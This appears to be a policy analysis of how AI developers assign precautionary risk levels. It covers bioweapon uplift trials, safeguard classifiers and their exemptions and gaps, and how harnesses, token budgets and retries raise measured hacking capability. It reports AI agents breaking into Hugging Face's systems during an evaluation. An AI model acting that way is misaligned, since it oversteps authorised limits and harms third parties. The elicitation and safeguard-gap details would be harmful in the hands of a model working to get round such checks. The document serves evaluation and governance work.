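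Anthropic then found that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3. Opus 4 did clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet on some of the tests that stand in for weapons work, and some outside testers said that it behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tried. In the most informative of these tests, a controlled trial, participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic later published the scores side by side in its *Risk Report* (2026).

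| Help available | Score | Multiple of the internet-only score |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |
| Anthropic's mark for ASL-3 | About 70% | 2.8 |

Opus 4 fell short of the 70% mark, but its margin of error (50% to 76%) includes it. Sonnet 4's margin (31% to 53%) is entirely below the mark. This is a fair illustration of what "cannot rule out" means, and it gives a reason for treating the two models differently. Deloitte's biosecurity staff reached a similar view after three days of conversations with the models. They thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in parts of the process and Sonnet 4 was close to 3.7 Sonnet.

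The trial still measures planning on paper. Every participant who used Opus 4 made critical errors, and Anthropic's summary does not give the number of participants. But the trial used the unprotected model, unlike OpenAI's quiz study of ChatGPT agent, and Anthropic published a comparison with the related model that the trial left out. OpenAI did not explain its omission of o3 with such a comparison.

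Because Anthropic attached the designation to the model, the main protections applied wherever customers could reach Opus 4, including through other companies' cloud services. Classifiers checked users' messages and the model's answers, and blocked a narrow range of harmful information in real time. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of forbidden, borderline and acceptable requests. It backed them up with slower monitoring, payments to people who reported jailbreaks, and searches of black markets for jailbreaks on sale.

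At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also named chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic did not try to stop people extracting single, commonly available facts. Like OpenAI, it expected a real attacker to need dozens of answers over weeks or months.

The security part of ASL-3 protected the model weights with more than 100 new controls. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are very large files, copying them would be slow, giving Anthropic time to notice a theft. Anthropic did not aim to stop government attackers who specifically target it, or insiders with access to the systems that process the weights.

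### Who used ASL-3 models without the filters

From the start, Anthropic let vetted organisations apply for exemptions from some of the classifiers. By February 2026, one large life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other people had them. Anthropic also offered Claude Gov, a version for national security work, without requiring classifiers. Any number of users with US Secret or Top Secret clearance could have access, and Anthropic did not monitor their use. The government's vetting and isolated networks took the place of the classifiers.

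One designation can cover products with different safeguards. Anthropic assigns any model derived from another the same level as its parent, so Claude Gov counted as ASL-3 when it ran on an ASL-3 model, even though its users were not subject to the classifiers. The designation identifies the standard Anthropic must satisfy, but the filters that apply depend on the product.

Anthropic also left one surface without its biological classifiers by accident. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an August 2026 article in The Next Web, describes Anthropic's second Risk Report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models, because a setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging. About 50,000 people had access, and vendors had vetted them, often poorly.

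When Anthropic searched the transcripts afterwards, it flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from its own teams or deliberate testing, and staff who read the 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased the real-world risk. Still, it raised its risk assessment in February 2026 from "very low" to "low", and said the discovery made it more likely that other unknown gaps existed.

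A designation on the weights is meant to prevent this kind of omission by covering every surface automatically, but someone still has to connect the safeguards to each one. Anthropic's February report describes regular checks that its own service and two cloud platforms block the same test prompts, but those checks could find faults only on the surfaces Anthropic had thought to include.

### What each reason covers

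Developers gave three main reasons for their precautionary designations in 2025, and the reasons do not all support a designation of the same scope. Anthropic and Google said they could not rule out a capability, and OpenAI in effect said the same. OpenAI also said that minor improvements can add up, in the case of ChatGPT agent, and that it wanted to be ready for later updates, in the case of gpt-5-thinking.

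When a developer cannot rule out a risk, its doubt applies to whatever it tested. Anthropic tested Opus 4 with its safeguards removed, so its doubt applied to the model's weights, and therefore to every product running them. If a developer tests a model only inside an agent, its doubt applies to the model and agent together.

Because the argument from small gains concerns a series of models, it applies almost as well to the model just before the newest one. This makes o3 hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account of ChatGPT agent.

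Readiness concerns the developer's staff and systems, and through them all the models it expects to release, so it is not specific to any one model.

Anthropic combined two of these reasons in May 2025. It had ASL-3 safeguards ready, and the test results led it to use them for Opus 4 but not for Sonnet 4.

### A rule for deciding

A developer unsure whether a release meets the threshold can compare the harm it expects the safeguards to prevent with the burden they impose. Let p be the chance that the release meets the threshold, and H the expected harm if it does and the developer adds no safeguards. Let r be the share of that harm the safeguards remove, and C the burden they impose, including refusals of legitimate requests.

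Without safeguards, the expected harm is p × H. With them, the developer faces the remaining harm, p × H × (1 − r), plus the cost C. The second total is smaller, and the developer should designate, when

p × H × r > C.

The smallest chance that justifies a designation is therefore C ÷ (H × r).

Suppose Harrow, the invented developer, is about to release a new agent and considers its first year. All of these numbers are invented too.

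- Harrow puts the chance that the agent meets the threshold at 20%, so p = 0.2.
- If it does, an unprotected release adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that would cost $1 trillion, so H = $100 million.
- The safeguards would remove 70% of that harm, so r = 0.7.
- Monitoring and review would cost $3 million. The filters would also block 250,000 legitimate requests, which Harrow values at $20 each, or $5 million, so C = $8 million.

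The expected benefit is 0.2 × $100 million × 0.7 = $14 million. That is more than $8 million, so Harrow should designate the agent even though it thinks the agent is probably below the threshold. The break-even chance is 8 ÷ 70, or about 11%.

The result depends heavily on H, the number Harrow knows least about. If the added chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000, the benefit falls to $1.4 million and the designation is not worth its cost. Real developers also have difficulty estimating this risk. Anthropic said in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that it could not make confident quantitative statements about the risk of catastrophic harm. It set a qualitative goal of identifying the most likely ways an attacker could use its models and putting significant obstacles in the way. It also rejected readings of its policy that would impose burdens out of proportion to the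 benefits, so it was making a similar comparison without numerical estimates.

The formula also understates the case for caution because it treats a release just below the threshold as harmless, even though that model is nearly as useful to an attacker as one just above it.

The scope of a designation affects r, so a narrow designation can fail the test when a wider one passes. Suppose Harrow also sells an older agent with the same dangerous ability and leaves it undesignated. If half of the harm the safeguards would have prevented happens anyway because attackers switch to the older agent, r falls to 0.35 and the benefit to $7 million, less than the $8 million cost. If Harrow protects the older agent as well for another $4 million, the total cost is $12 million and the benefit returns to the full $14 million.

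The calculation also needs a term for readiness. If Harrow thinks there is only a 2% chance that the agent meets the threshold, the safeguards prevent $1.4 million of expected harm. But if a year of practice with them is worth another $7 million because a more dangerous model is coming, the total benefit is $8.4 million and Harrow should still designate the agent. Outsiders who see only the designation cannot tell whether Harrow put the chance at 20% or 2%.

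### What happened to the 2025 precautions

No developer appears to have confirmed that a release it treated with precaution in 2025 had crossed the threshold. Within about three months, Google ruled out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the critical level, but it did not publish its analysis.

In March 2026, OpenAI in effect withdrew its doubt about GPT-5 while citing the laboratory trial with beginners to justify its rating of GPT-5.4 mini. Very few people in either group finished the work, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. OpenAI does not seem to have published a similar conclusion about ChatGPT agent, and it has kept treating its newer flagship models as High in biology.

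In May 2025 Anthropic said that it was still evaluating Opus 4 and might remove the ASL-3 protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold. In February 2026 it wrote that its ASL-3 models "potentially do meet" the threshold, but that it was highly uncertain. This was because it did not know enough about the skills of likely attackers, experts disagreed about how much hands-on know-how matters, and its tests used harmless substitutes for the real tasks.

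By then Anthropic was using Opus 4 as the reference point for other models, and it required ASL-3 for any model whose general ability was similar or greater, as judged by automated tests. It reserved the expensive human trials for weaker models that might qualify for ASL-2. Sonnet 4.5 came under ASL-3, while the smaller Haiku 4.5 stayed under ASL-2, with a score of 0.76 on one virology task where the threshold was 0.8. So Anthropic now gathers its best evidence to decide which models can stay below ASL-3, and much less to find out whether ASL-3 was correct for Opus 4.

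Anthropic has since replaced the threshold and focused on chemical and biological weapons, because access to materials limits radiological and nuclear attacks more than knowledge does. In June 2026 it treated Mythos 5 as having the capability described in the new CB-1 threshold. A news item on the investment platform Webull reported in August that Anthropic was "acting as though" its models had crossed the threshold for significant help with such weapons. That wording is firmer than "potentially", but it describes how Anthropic behaves and does not confirm that Opus 4 has the capability.

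### Objections

Anthropic's experience supports the complaint that a developer may never find out whether a precautionary label was needed. A company has little reason to pay for a trial that could only show whether an old model needed the protections it already has. The result may matter little for protection once stronger models arrive, since they will need the safeguards anyway. But it would also show whether the cheaper tests are reliable, and developers use those tests to clear their smaller models. Developers could promise to publish a conclusion by a set date, even if it is that they still don't know.

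Another objection is that the label may demand little of a developer. Once a developer has built a monitor for one model, extending it to the next mainly takes computing power and wrongly blocks some requests, so the company gets credit for caution that required little of it. The simplest reply is that protection against a severe harm is worthwhile even when it is easy to provide, and making it easy was part of the point of preparing early. Anthropic also committed considerable resources before the launch, and 5.2% of its employees were working on security or related jobs by May 2025.

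But the objection does expose a gap in the evidence. In all four cases from 2025, the developer had its safeguards ready when it released the product, so these cases don't show what a company would do if it had the same doubt and caution meant delaying a launch. A delay would make C much larger and give the company a strong incentive to decide that p is small.

Precautionary labels may also blur what a threshold means. OpenAI has used the word High for models that it thought might have a dangerous capability, including GPT-5, which it later decided lacked that capability. Customers and regulators therefore cannot tell from the label how worried to be. A developer that gets used to this uncertainty may start to treat the threshold as movable. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the newsletter writer thezvi (2026) expects AI companies to change a threshold, or otherwise get around it, when a model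 crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to act as if a threshold has been crossed when a model is obviously risky but technically below it. He would prefer them to honour thresholds even when they think a crossing should not count.

In May 2026, weeks before it released Mythos 5, Anthropic changed its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The threshold had covered models that can "significantly help" attackers, and it now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic said the revision better tracked the threat it was concerned about, which may be right. But it also said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, so the model would apparently have met the old wording.

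Developers could reduce the confusion by publishing two statements for each release, one about what they believe the model can do and one about which safeguards they apply. Anthropic came close to this in February 2026, when it listed its models' protection levels and separately said how uncertain it was about the threshold. OpenAI still uses the single word High for both, so readers have to look in the system card to tell them apart.

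## How much tools and extra computation raise a model's capability

When a developer gives a risk designation to an agent or a reasoning setting but not to related products, it assumes that the product adds dangerous capability to the underlying model. The best-known comparisons from 2025 cannot test this assumption because the weights differed as well as the product. ChatGPT agent did better than o3 at searching the literature, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on Google's benchmarks. A fair test runs the same weights with different tools, harnesses or amounts of computation.

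### One model, two harnesses

One very large gap of this kind appears on ARC-AGI-3, a test unrelated to weapons. It is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them, and a model's score depends on how few moves it needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by the benchmark's maker, ARC Prize, reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. The better run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

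ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every developer's models the same minimal interface. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves Astra's private reasoning from one request to the next, and when the conversation gets too long, it replaces the older part with a summary, a process called compaction.

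| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings, so the gap between them is not due only to the harness. But the harness made a large difference at every setting. Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. Reasoning effort greatly affected scores with the Standard harness but had little effect with the Provider Adapter, where there was almost no room left to improve.

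Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little reasoning. ARC Prize does not explain why. This may be because a model without private reasoning has to write its reasoning in its visible notes, which the harness keeps.

ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the comparable figure because every model gets the same interface. It also thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It now publishes both scores with labels. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that much of the coverage, including the site's own, mixed up the two scores by comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol got on the Standard harness.

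For a safety assessment, the higher score matters more, because a capability threshold concerns what an attacker could get a model to do. A neutral harness is a good way to compare developers' models, but a developer that ran its weapons tests in a minimal harness could conclude that a model is below the threshold when it does far better with two features switched on.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes a test of GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. Sol scored 13.3% in the official harness, which OpenAI found discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. With reasoning retained and compaction on, Sol scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as much text. Anyone with API access to OpenAI's models can turn on both settings. OpenAI has an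 interest in showing its model at its best, but ARC Prize's own result for Astra is consistent with this finding.

Remembering what happened many moves ago helps in puzzle games, so results from them probably overstate how much these settings would help on a shorter task. They also don't measure how much a harness raises skill at hacking or biology.

### Time and repeated attempts

Some of the best evidence on hacking comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an experiment in which AISI and Irregular each ran models released before and during November 2025 on their own private hacking tasks for much longer than usual. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. About 8% of its tasks were solved only when it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Attempts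 at the larger budget cost around $10 on average, and none cost as much as $60, so a lone attacker could afford them.

Success rose by about the same number of points each time the budget doubled. AISI's example is a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling would add about 5.4 points. A developer that designates models at 20% would clear this model if it tested with 10 million tokens, where the success rate would be about 17.5%, but would designate it if it tested with 20 million, where the rate would be about 23%.

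AISI said its experiment had too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely and could not fully separate the effect of the harness from that of the model. It also cited METR results suggesting that the gains may not hold for all software tasks. But newer models made better use of the extra budget than older ones, so a test with a small fixed budget will probably understate the capability of each new generation by more than the last.

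A fixed budget also cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that its simulated network attack, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model it tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Yet AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens when it estimates how long a hacking task models can complete. Like ARC Prize's Standard harness, the limit makes models easier to compare but hides some of what they can do.

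In a broader study from the same institute that covers other fields, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks in one shared harness. They gave each model a very large token budget, compaction and up to 999 submissions. Each model attempted each task five times under each of two conditions. In one, it learned whether each submission was correct, and in the other, only that its answer had been saved.

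| Benchmark | Gain from the usual token budget to the study's maximum, in points | Gain from repeated submissions, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 0.3 | 14.2 |

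The two columns overlap, so they cannot be added together. The gains from larger budgets on the first two benchmarks varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 problems. The gains on software tasks are tiny partly because testers usually already allow millions of tokens for them. The Decoder, a news site, reported that success on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% when AISI raised the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens.

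McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if any of its submissions was correct, but a real user has to know which answer to trust. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9.3 when it was not. Extra attempts are therefore probably more useful for hacking than for biology. An attacker who tries ten versions of an exploit finds out within minutes whether one works. Someone with ten versions of a laboratory procedure might need months to test them, and has to pay for the failed ones.

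The study also compared one long attempt with several shorter parallel attempts on the same total budget. Parallel attempts helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, where the model answers questions without tools, and least on tasks where it works in a persistent environment. If that holds for dangerous subjects, a parallel mode like Deep Think should improve answers to biology questions more than it improves network attacks. Consistent with this, Google found that Deep Think solved few of the company's hardest hacking challenges.

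None of the five benchmarks tests knowledge of weapons, and there is less controlled evidence on biology than on hacking. SecureBio noted in OpenAI's GPT-5 system card that scores on a long virology design task varied strongly with the model's configuration, but the card does not break down the variation.

### The smaller model that worked for longer

OpenAI's cyber range tests for GPT-5 suggest that a model can fail because it stops too soon. The company ran each model 30 times in each of five simulated networks. Without help, gpt-5-thinking solved none of them, while the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini twice solved a small network where the attacker must gain higher permissions. When OpenAI gave the models a rough plan, gpt-5-thinking occasionally solved two of the simpler networks. The mini model solved the permissions network consistently and two other simple ones a few times. It was also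 the first model to break into a more realistic network that imitates an online shop.

The mini model and gpt-5-thinking did about equally well on capture-the-flag puzzles, so the mini model does not seem to have more hacking knowledge. OpenAI thinks the mini model probably did better on network attacks because gpt-5-thinking typically has shorter runs. A network attack takes many steps, and a model that stops early does not reach the steps where its knowledge would help.

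This explanation is plausible, but the comparison is not a controlled test of it because the two models also have different weights. The unaided result is also weak evidence, since a model with a true success rate of 2 in 30 would fail all 30 attempts about one time in eight. The results with a plan are stronger evidence. OpenAI could check its explanation by running gpt-5-thinking in a harness that tells it to continue whenever it tries to stop, which an attacker could write in an afternoon.

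The number of attempts matters too. In July 2025, ChatGPT agent failed the permissions scenario in all 16 of its unaided attempts. In August, OpenAI gave it 30 attempts and it succeeded once. A model with a true success rate of 1 in 30 would fail 16 times in a row about 58% of the time.

### Why a test score is a lower bound

A model that completes a task has the ability, but when a model fails, testers learn only that it failed with the instructions, tools, time and number of tries it was given. This is why OpenAI treats its dangerous-capability results as lower bounds. In its deep research system card, OpenAI says it aims to test the "worst known case", which may not be the worst possible case.

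A developer can check how far to trust a low score by testing at several computation budgets. If the score stops rising well before the largest budget, more computation in the same harness probably won't change the result. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the developer has measured only part of what the model can do. In AISI's capture-the-flag tests, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. A flat curve doesn't rule out a gain from a different harness, so the developer has to test other harnesses separately.

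A score can also be too high because of contamination, when a model with a web browser finds the test's answers online. OpenAI's deep research system card gives examples from capture-the-flag puzzles. In the clearest case, the model opens a published solution and copies out the hidden string. In less clear cases, it comes across part of a solution, or the puzzle's source code, without looking for it. OpenAI does not count finding a solution to a different puzzle as contamination.

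The problem also occurs outside OpenAI's tests. *Search time Contamination*, a paper from the data company Scale AI, found that models with search did much better on Humanity's Last Exam when they came across a public copy that included the answers.

OpenAI blocks websites that hold answers, uses a classifier to flag suspicious runs, and writes new tests that it never publishes. For deep research, it also counted the contaminated hacking attempts as successes, and the total still did not reach High.

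Whether looking something up counts as cheating depends on what the test is for. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o3 answered 54% correctly without the web and 95% with browsing. Someone who wants a fact benefits from all of that gain. But uplift means help beyond what a person could get without the AI system, so a model adds little by finding a page the person would have found anyway. Finding a test's answer key is even weaker evidence of uplift, because nobody has published an answer key for the problems an attacker would face.

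Browsing can also bring out real ability. Models did somewhat better with browsing on OpenAI's multiple-choice questions about unwritten laboratory know-how, and they cannot have been copying the answers because OpenAI had never published the questions. Browsing made no difference to ChatGPT agent's performance on a test of reproducing AI research papers, although the code for the papers was online. A developer therefore can't correct for browsing by subtracting a standard amount from every score.

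### Harnesses built after the assessment

A developer assesses a model with the harnesses it has at the time, but other people then write better harnesses for the same weights. Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for building agents, says its harness took Claude Opus 5 to 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3, compared with the model's existing score of 30.16%. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, so it deserves some caution. But if ARC-AGI-3 had been a test of dangerous ability, an assessment that cleared Opus 5 at 30% would have been valid only until somebody wrote that harness.

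The evidence from hacking is more modest. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) compared several harnesses on 33 hacking challenges, using the same model throughout. The best single harness solved 15. Four harnesses solved 17 between them, and 19 when they could share findings as they worked. Luck and the extra computation needed to run several harnesses may each explain part of that gain of four. Still, the harnesses included Claude Code and Codex, which are ordinary coding tools, so an attacker wouldn't need specialist software to try this.

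Harnesses may add less capability as models improve. *Cochise* (2026), a paper on a harness for automated penetration testing, raises the possibility that newer models will do by themselves what a harness does for them today. Astra's behavior in another ARC-AGI-3 harness gives some support for this. That harness let Astra run its own code, and Astra wrote tools for each game as it played, including a maze solver.

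This gives little reassurance about a model that a developer has already cleared, since the old model doesn't learn to do these things. *Cochise* also cites earlier work in which harnesses improved smaller models on attacks across several machines. However, AISI found that older models gained less from larger token budgets, so for an old model, a harness that supplies structure is probably a bigger concern than a longer run. A developer can allow for this by leaving a margin below the threshold, or by retesting the old model when a much better harness appears.

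### Which gains belong to the product

Most of the gains in these studies are available to anyone who can program and pay for API access.

| What raises capability | Can an API customer add it? | What the developer can keep inside its product |
|---|---|---|
| A loop, memory and a command line | Yes, often with free software | Very little |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | Yes, if the API offers them | The private reasoning itself, which the customer can't see or copy |
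| Longer runs and repeated attempts | Yes, by paying for them | Reasoning settings that the API does not offer |
| Web search | Yes, through an outside search tool | Its own search system |
| Access to accounts, files and payments | Yes, for accounts the customer controls | Ready-made connections and a hosted browser |
| Training in using tools | No, because it is in the weights | A model that it sells only inside the product |

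A product's limits, such as those on ChatGPT agent's terminal, can also make it less capable than a version that a customer builds. *Cochise* points out that a harness handles every action the model takes, so it is a natural place to record actions and block dangerous ones. A developer loses that control when customers write their own harnesses.

Customers cannot reproduce the capability a model gains from being trained to use tools, which gave OpenAI a possible reason to treat ChatGPT agent differently from o3. The model behind ChatGPT agent was not available through the API at launch, so the closest customers could come was running o3 in their own harness, and OpenAI published no results for that combination. The parallel computation in gpt-5-thinking-pro is much easier to imitate, like the parallel mode in the Harrow example, so OpenAI was right to designate gpt-5-thinking both with and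 without it.

OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns novices, so what a capable programmer can do is also the wrong standard for that part of the question. A novice may not know how to write a harness or judge ten competing answers. A finished agent that searches, compares sources and works unsupervised could therefore be a real gain for novices, even if it offers an engineer nothing new. Free harnesses and AI coding tools are reducing this difference between novices and engineers, but it probably hasn't disappeared. OpenAI could measure it by giving one group of beginners the agent and another the same model in plain chat. Its quiz study had no plain-chat group, so it could not separate the product's contribution from the model's.

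## Whether company frameworks and laws cover products

Suppose Harrow, the invented developer, has sold Lantern as plain chat for six months. Lantern scored 40 on the laboratory questions, below Harrow's threshold of 60, so Harrow gave it no risk designation. Harrow now gives the same weights a browser and a terminal, does no further training, and sells the result as an agent, which would score 65 if tested. If Harrow promised only to assess new models, it can launch the agent without a test because it has not made a new model, but if it promised to assess new products, it has to test the agent.

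The same case can be used to test real developers' rules and the laws on advanced AI. Most of the answers depend on a word such as "significant" or "material", which the developer interprets for itself.

### OpenAI's scope clause

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 applies to "any new or updated deployment" that meets two conditions. The deployment must have a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, and no existing Safeguards Report may already deal with the risks of that threshold. OpenAI gives four examples:

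- every frontier model that it plans to release outside the company;
- an agentic system that substantially extends the frontier of capability, including significant agents that only its own staff use;
- a significant change in how it deploys an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding "significant new features", if the existing reports no longer reasonably apply;
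- an incremental update or a distilled model with an unexpectedly large gain in capability.

Harrow's agent fits the example about new features almost exactly, so under this clause Harrow could not skip the assessment on the grounds that the weights were the same. It could still skip it by deciding that the agent had no plausible chance of reaching 60. Lantern with browsing scored 45, so if Harrow guessed that a terminal would add another five points, it would expect 50 and not run the test. The developer has to forecast the result before it knows whether it must run the test, and it will forecast too low if it underestimates how much a harness adds. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group decides ambiguous cases, but somebody has to notice the ambiguity and bring the case to the group.

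The example about agentic systems is narrower than it looks because it compares the agent with the frontier rather than the threshold. An agent built on a cheap older model may make that model dangerous without advancing the frontier. The general rule would still cover such an agent if the developer thought the threshold was within reach.

ChatGPT agent was both a new frontier model and an agentic system, so OpenAI had to assess it on either ground. The clause therefore doesn't settle whether the company designated a product or a model, though it helps explain the phrase "this launch". OpenAI's unit of review is the deployment, and the framework's change log refers to "covered launches". But OpenAI also tests "covered models", requires safeguards for "covered systems", and defines most of its thresholds by what "the model" can do. Two of the Critical thresholds cover a model used with tools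 or equipment. In cybersecurity, one route to Critical is "a tool-augmented model" that finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In biology, a model can reach Critical if someone can connect it to laboratory equipment and have it make a biological threat by itself.

### Why the first test matters most

If Harrow had tested Lantern with the best available harnesses, as OpenAI promises to do with its models, it would have found the score of 65 before selling the chat version and designated the weights from the start. Launching an agent later would have revealed nothing new. The scope clause is mainly useful when testers overlooked a harness or nobody had written it at the time of testing.

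OpenAI also says it watches for better ways to draw out a model's abilities and reassesses its evaluations "as needed". This could catch a harness written by an outsider, which would not reach the panel through an OpenAI launch. But OpenAI sets no deadline and does not commit to rerunning tests on models it has already cleared.

If testers look for the most that an attacker could get out of a model, two products with the same weights should receive the same finding. The findings could differ if testing depends on how people will access the model. OpenAI says its testers should tailor their methods to the access it expects people to have, for example by fine-tuning a model during testing if it plans to release the weights. By the same reasoning, a model available only through a chat box might need less testing with tools than a model on the API. That seems a fair argument for a company that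 keeps the model off the API and retests it if the plan changes. It would not have applied to o3, which customers could already put in their own harnesses.

### Safeguards for each deployment

OpenAI chooses safeguards for each deployment. Its staff list the plausible routes to severe harm in the planned release, choose safeguards for each route, and decide how to measure whether each safeguard works and what result is good enough. The Safeguards Report records these decisions, along with the remaining risk and any known limitations. The framework also allows for differences between customers, such as identity checks, usage limits and separate rules for trusted groups. A restricted version with lighter filters therefore fits well within the framework.

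OpenAI considers the risk that a misaligned model does harm by itself, as well as the risk that people misuse it. One argument it accepts in a Safeguards Report is that a misaligned model cannot act because the system around it withholds internet access, credentials and other tools. That argument would fail for Harrow's agent, which has a browser and a terminal. If Harrow had already designated Lantern and had relied on the argument for chat, it would need a new report for the agent, whatever the agent scored. But Harrow had cleared Lantern, so it has no Safeguards Report to invalidate, and the decision goes back to its forecast. The clause is therefore firmest for models that the developer already considers dangerous, and leaves more to judgement for those it has cleared.

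Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the threshold when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework lists no similar consideration for OpenAI's own undesignated models. In July 2025, the group could therefore have approved the safeguards on ChatGPT agent without asking whether an attacker would use o3 instead.

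The scope clause covers agents that only OpenAI's staff use, but the required safeguards depend on the capability area. High capability in biology requires OpenAI to protect the model's weights, but it requires safeguards against misuse only before an external release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on the April 2025 text, reads the rule the same way. High capability in cybersecurity also requires safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale use inside the company. An internal agent with a terminal would therefore need more safeguards if it reached High in cybersecurity than if it reached High in biology. That is defensible, since such an agent can attack computers directly but cannot grow a virus. The commentary expresses moderate worry about the thresholds, especially in cybersecurity, and notes that the framework contains very little about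 the tests themselves.

### OpenAI's rules after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The following month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out stricter rules for internal work. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After deciding on 7 August that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, it extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. It estimated that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computation as the work being monitored.

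These rules depend on a model and its tools together. Under such a rule, giving Lantern a terminal would trigger the monitoring without anyone having to forecast a score first. However, the rules concern OpenAI's internal work, and the general one applies only from a stated level of ability, so it would not cover a weaker model in a very good harness.

In the same post, OpenAI promised to revise the Preparedness Framework to better reflect future models and "the environments in which they operate". Such a revision could specify when a harness requires a new assessment. In the April 2025 text, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, and promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards adequate for that level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical under the existing framework, and the announcement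 included a section on the required safeguards.

OpenAI was still using the same two labels, High and Critical, in November. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the company released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers and rated it Critical, after rating the earlier GPT-5.6 Cyber High. OpenAI thus gave a specialised offering with restricted access its own rating.

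Later that month OpenAI described three stages for its models: research in sealed environments, use by its own staff, and release to outsiders. A model must pass a safety review to move to the next stage. The stages alone would not require a review of Harrow's agent, because Lantern reached the last stage when Harrow first sold it as a chat product. But OpenAI also promised to weigh a model's access as well as its capabilities, which would support a review because a terminal widens access.

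### Google DeepMind's "models or systems"

Google DeepMind's November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro described critical capability levels (CCLs) as levels at which "frontier AI models or systems" may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The mention of systems looks like a step towards assessing products, and it dates back at least to version 2.0 of the company's framework (Google DeepMind, 2025), which used the phrase "AI models or systems" in February. In both texts, however, the phrase is part of the definition of risk, and the commitments to test refer to models.

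Under version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google intended to regularly test its most powerful models and any that might show an exceptional gain over earlier ones. Google made no separate commitment for new products built on old models. Version 3, which took effect in September 2025, requires a full assessment when Google first releases a new frontier model outside the company. A later version of the model gets another assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

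Harrow's agent scores 25 points higher than Lantern's chat version, so it would qualify if Harrow treated it as a later version of the model and tested it. Google DeepMind tests for such gains with automated benchmarks and other methods, and says it may do so when a training run ends. Harrow has done no training, but Google DeepMind gives the training run only as an example. A careful team could therefore run the benchmarks on the agent too, though the wording does not require it to.

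Google relies more on its first test. Under version 2.0, it tried to give the model suitable scaffolding so that the test would also cover the systems people were likely to build with the model. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google likewise considers how far the model would cut a cyberattacker's costs "if integrated into an AI system". The alert threshold then adds a margin meant to last until the next round of tests.

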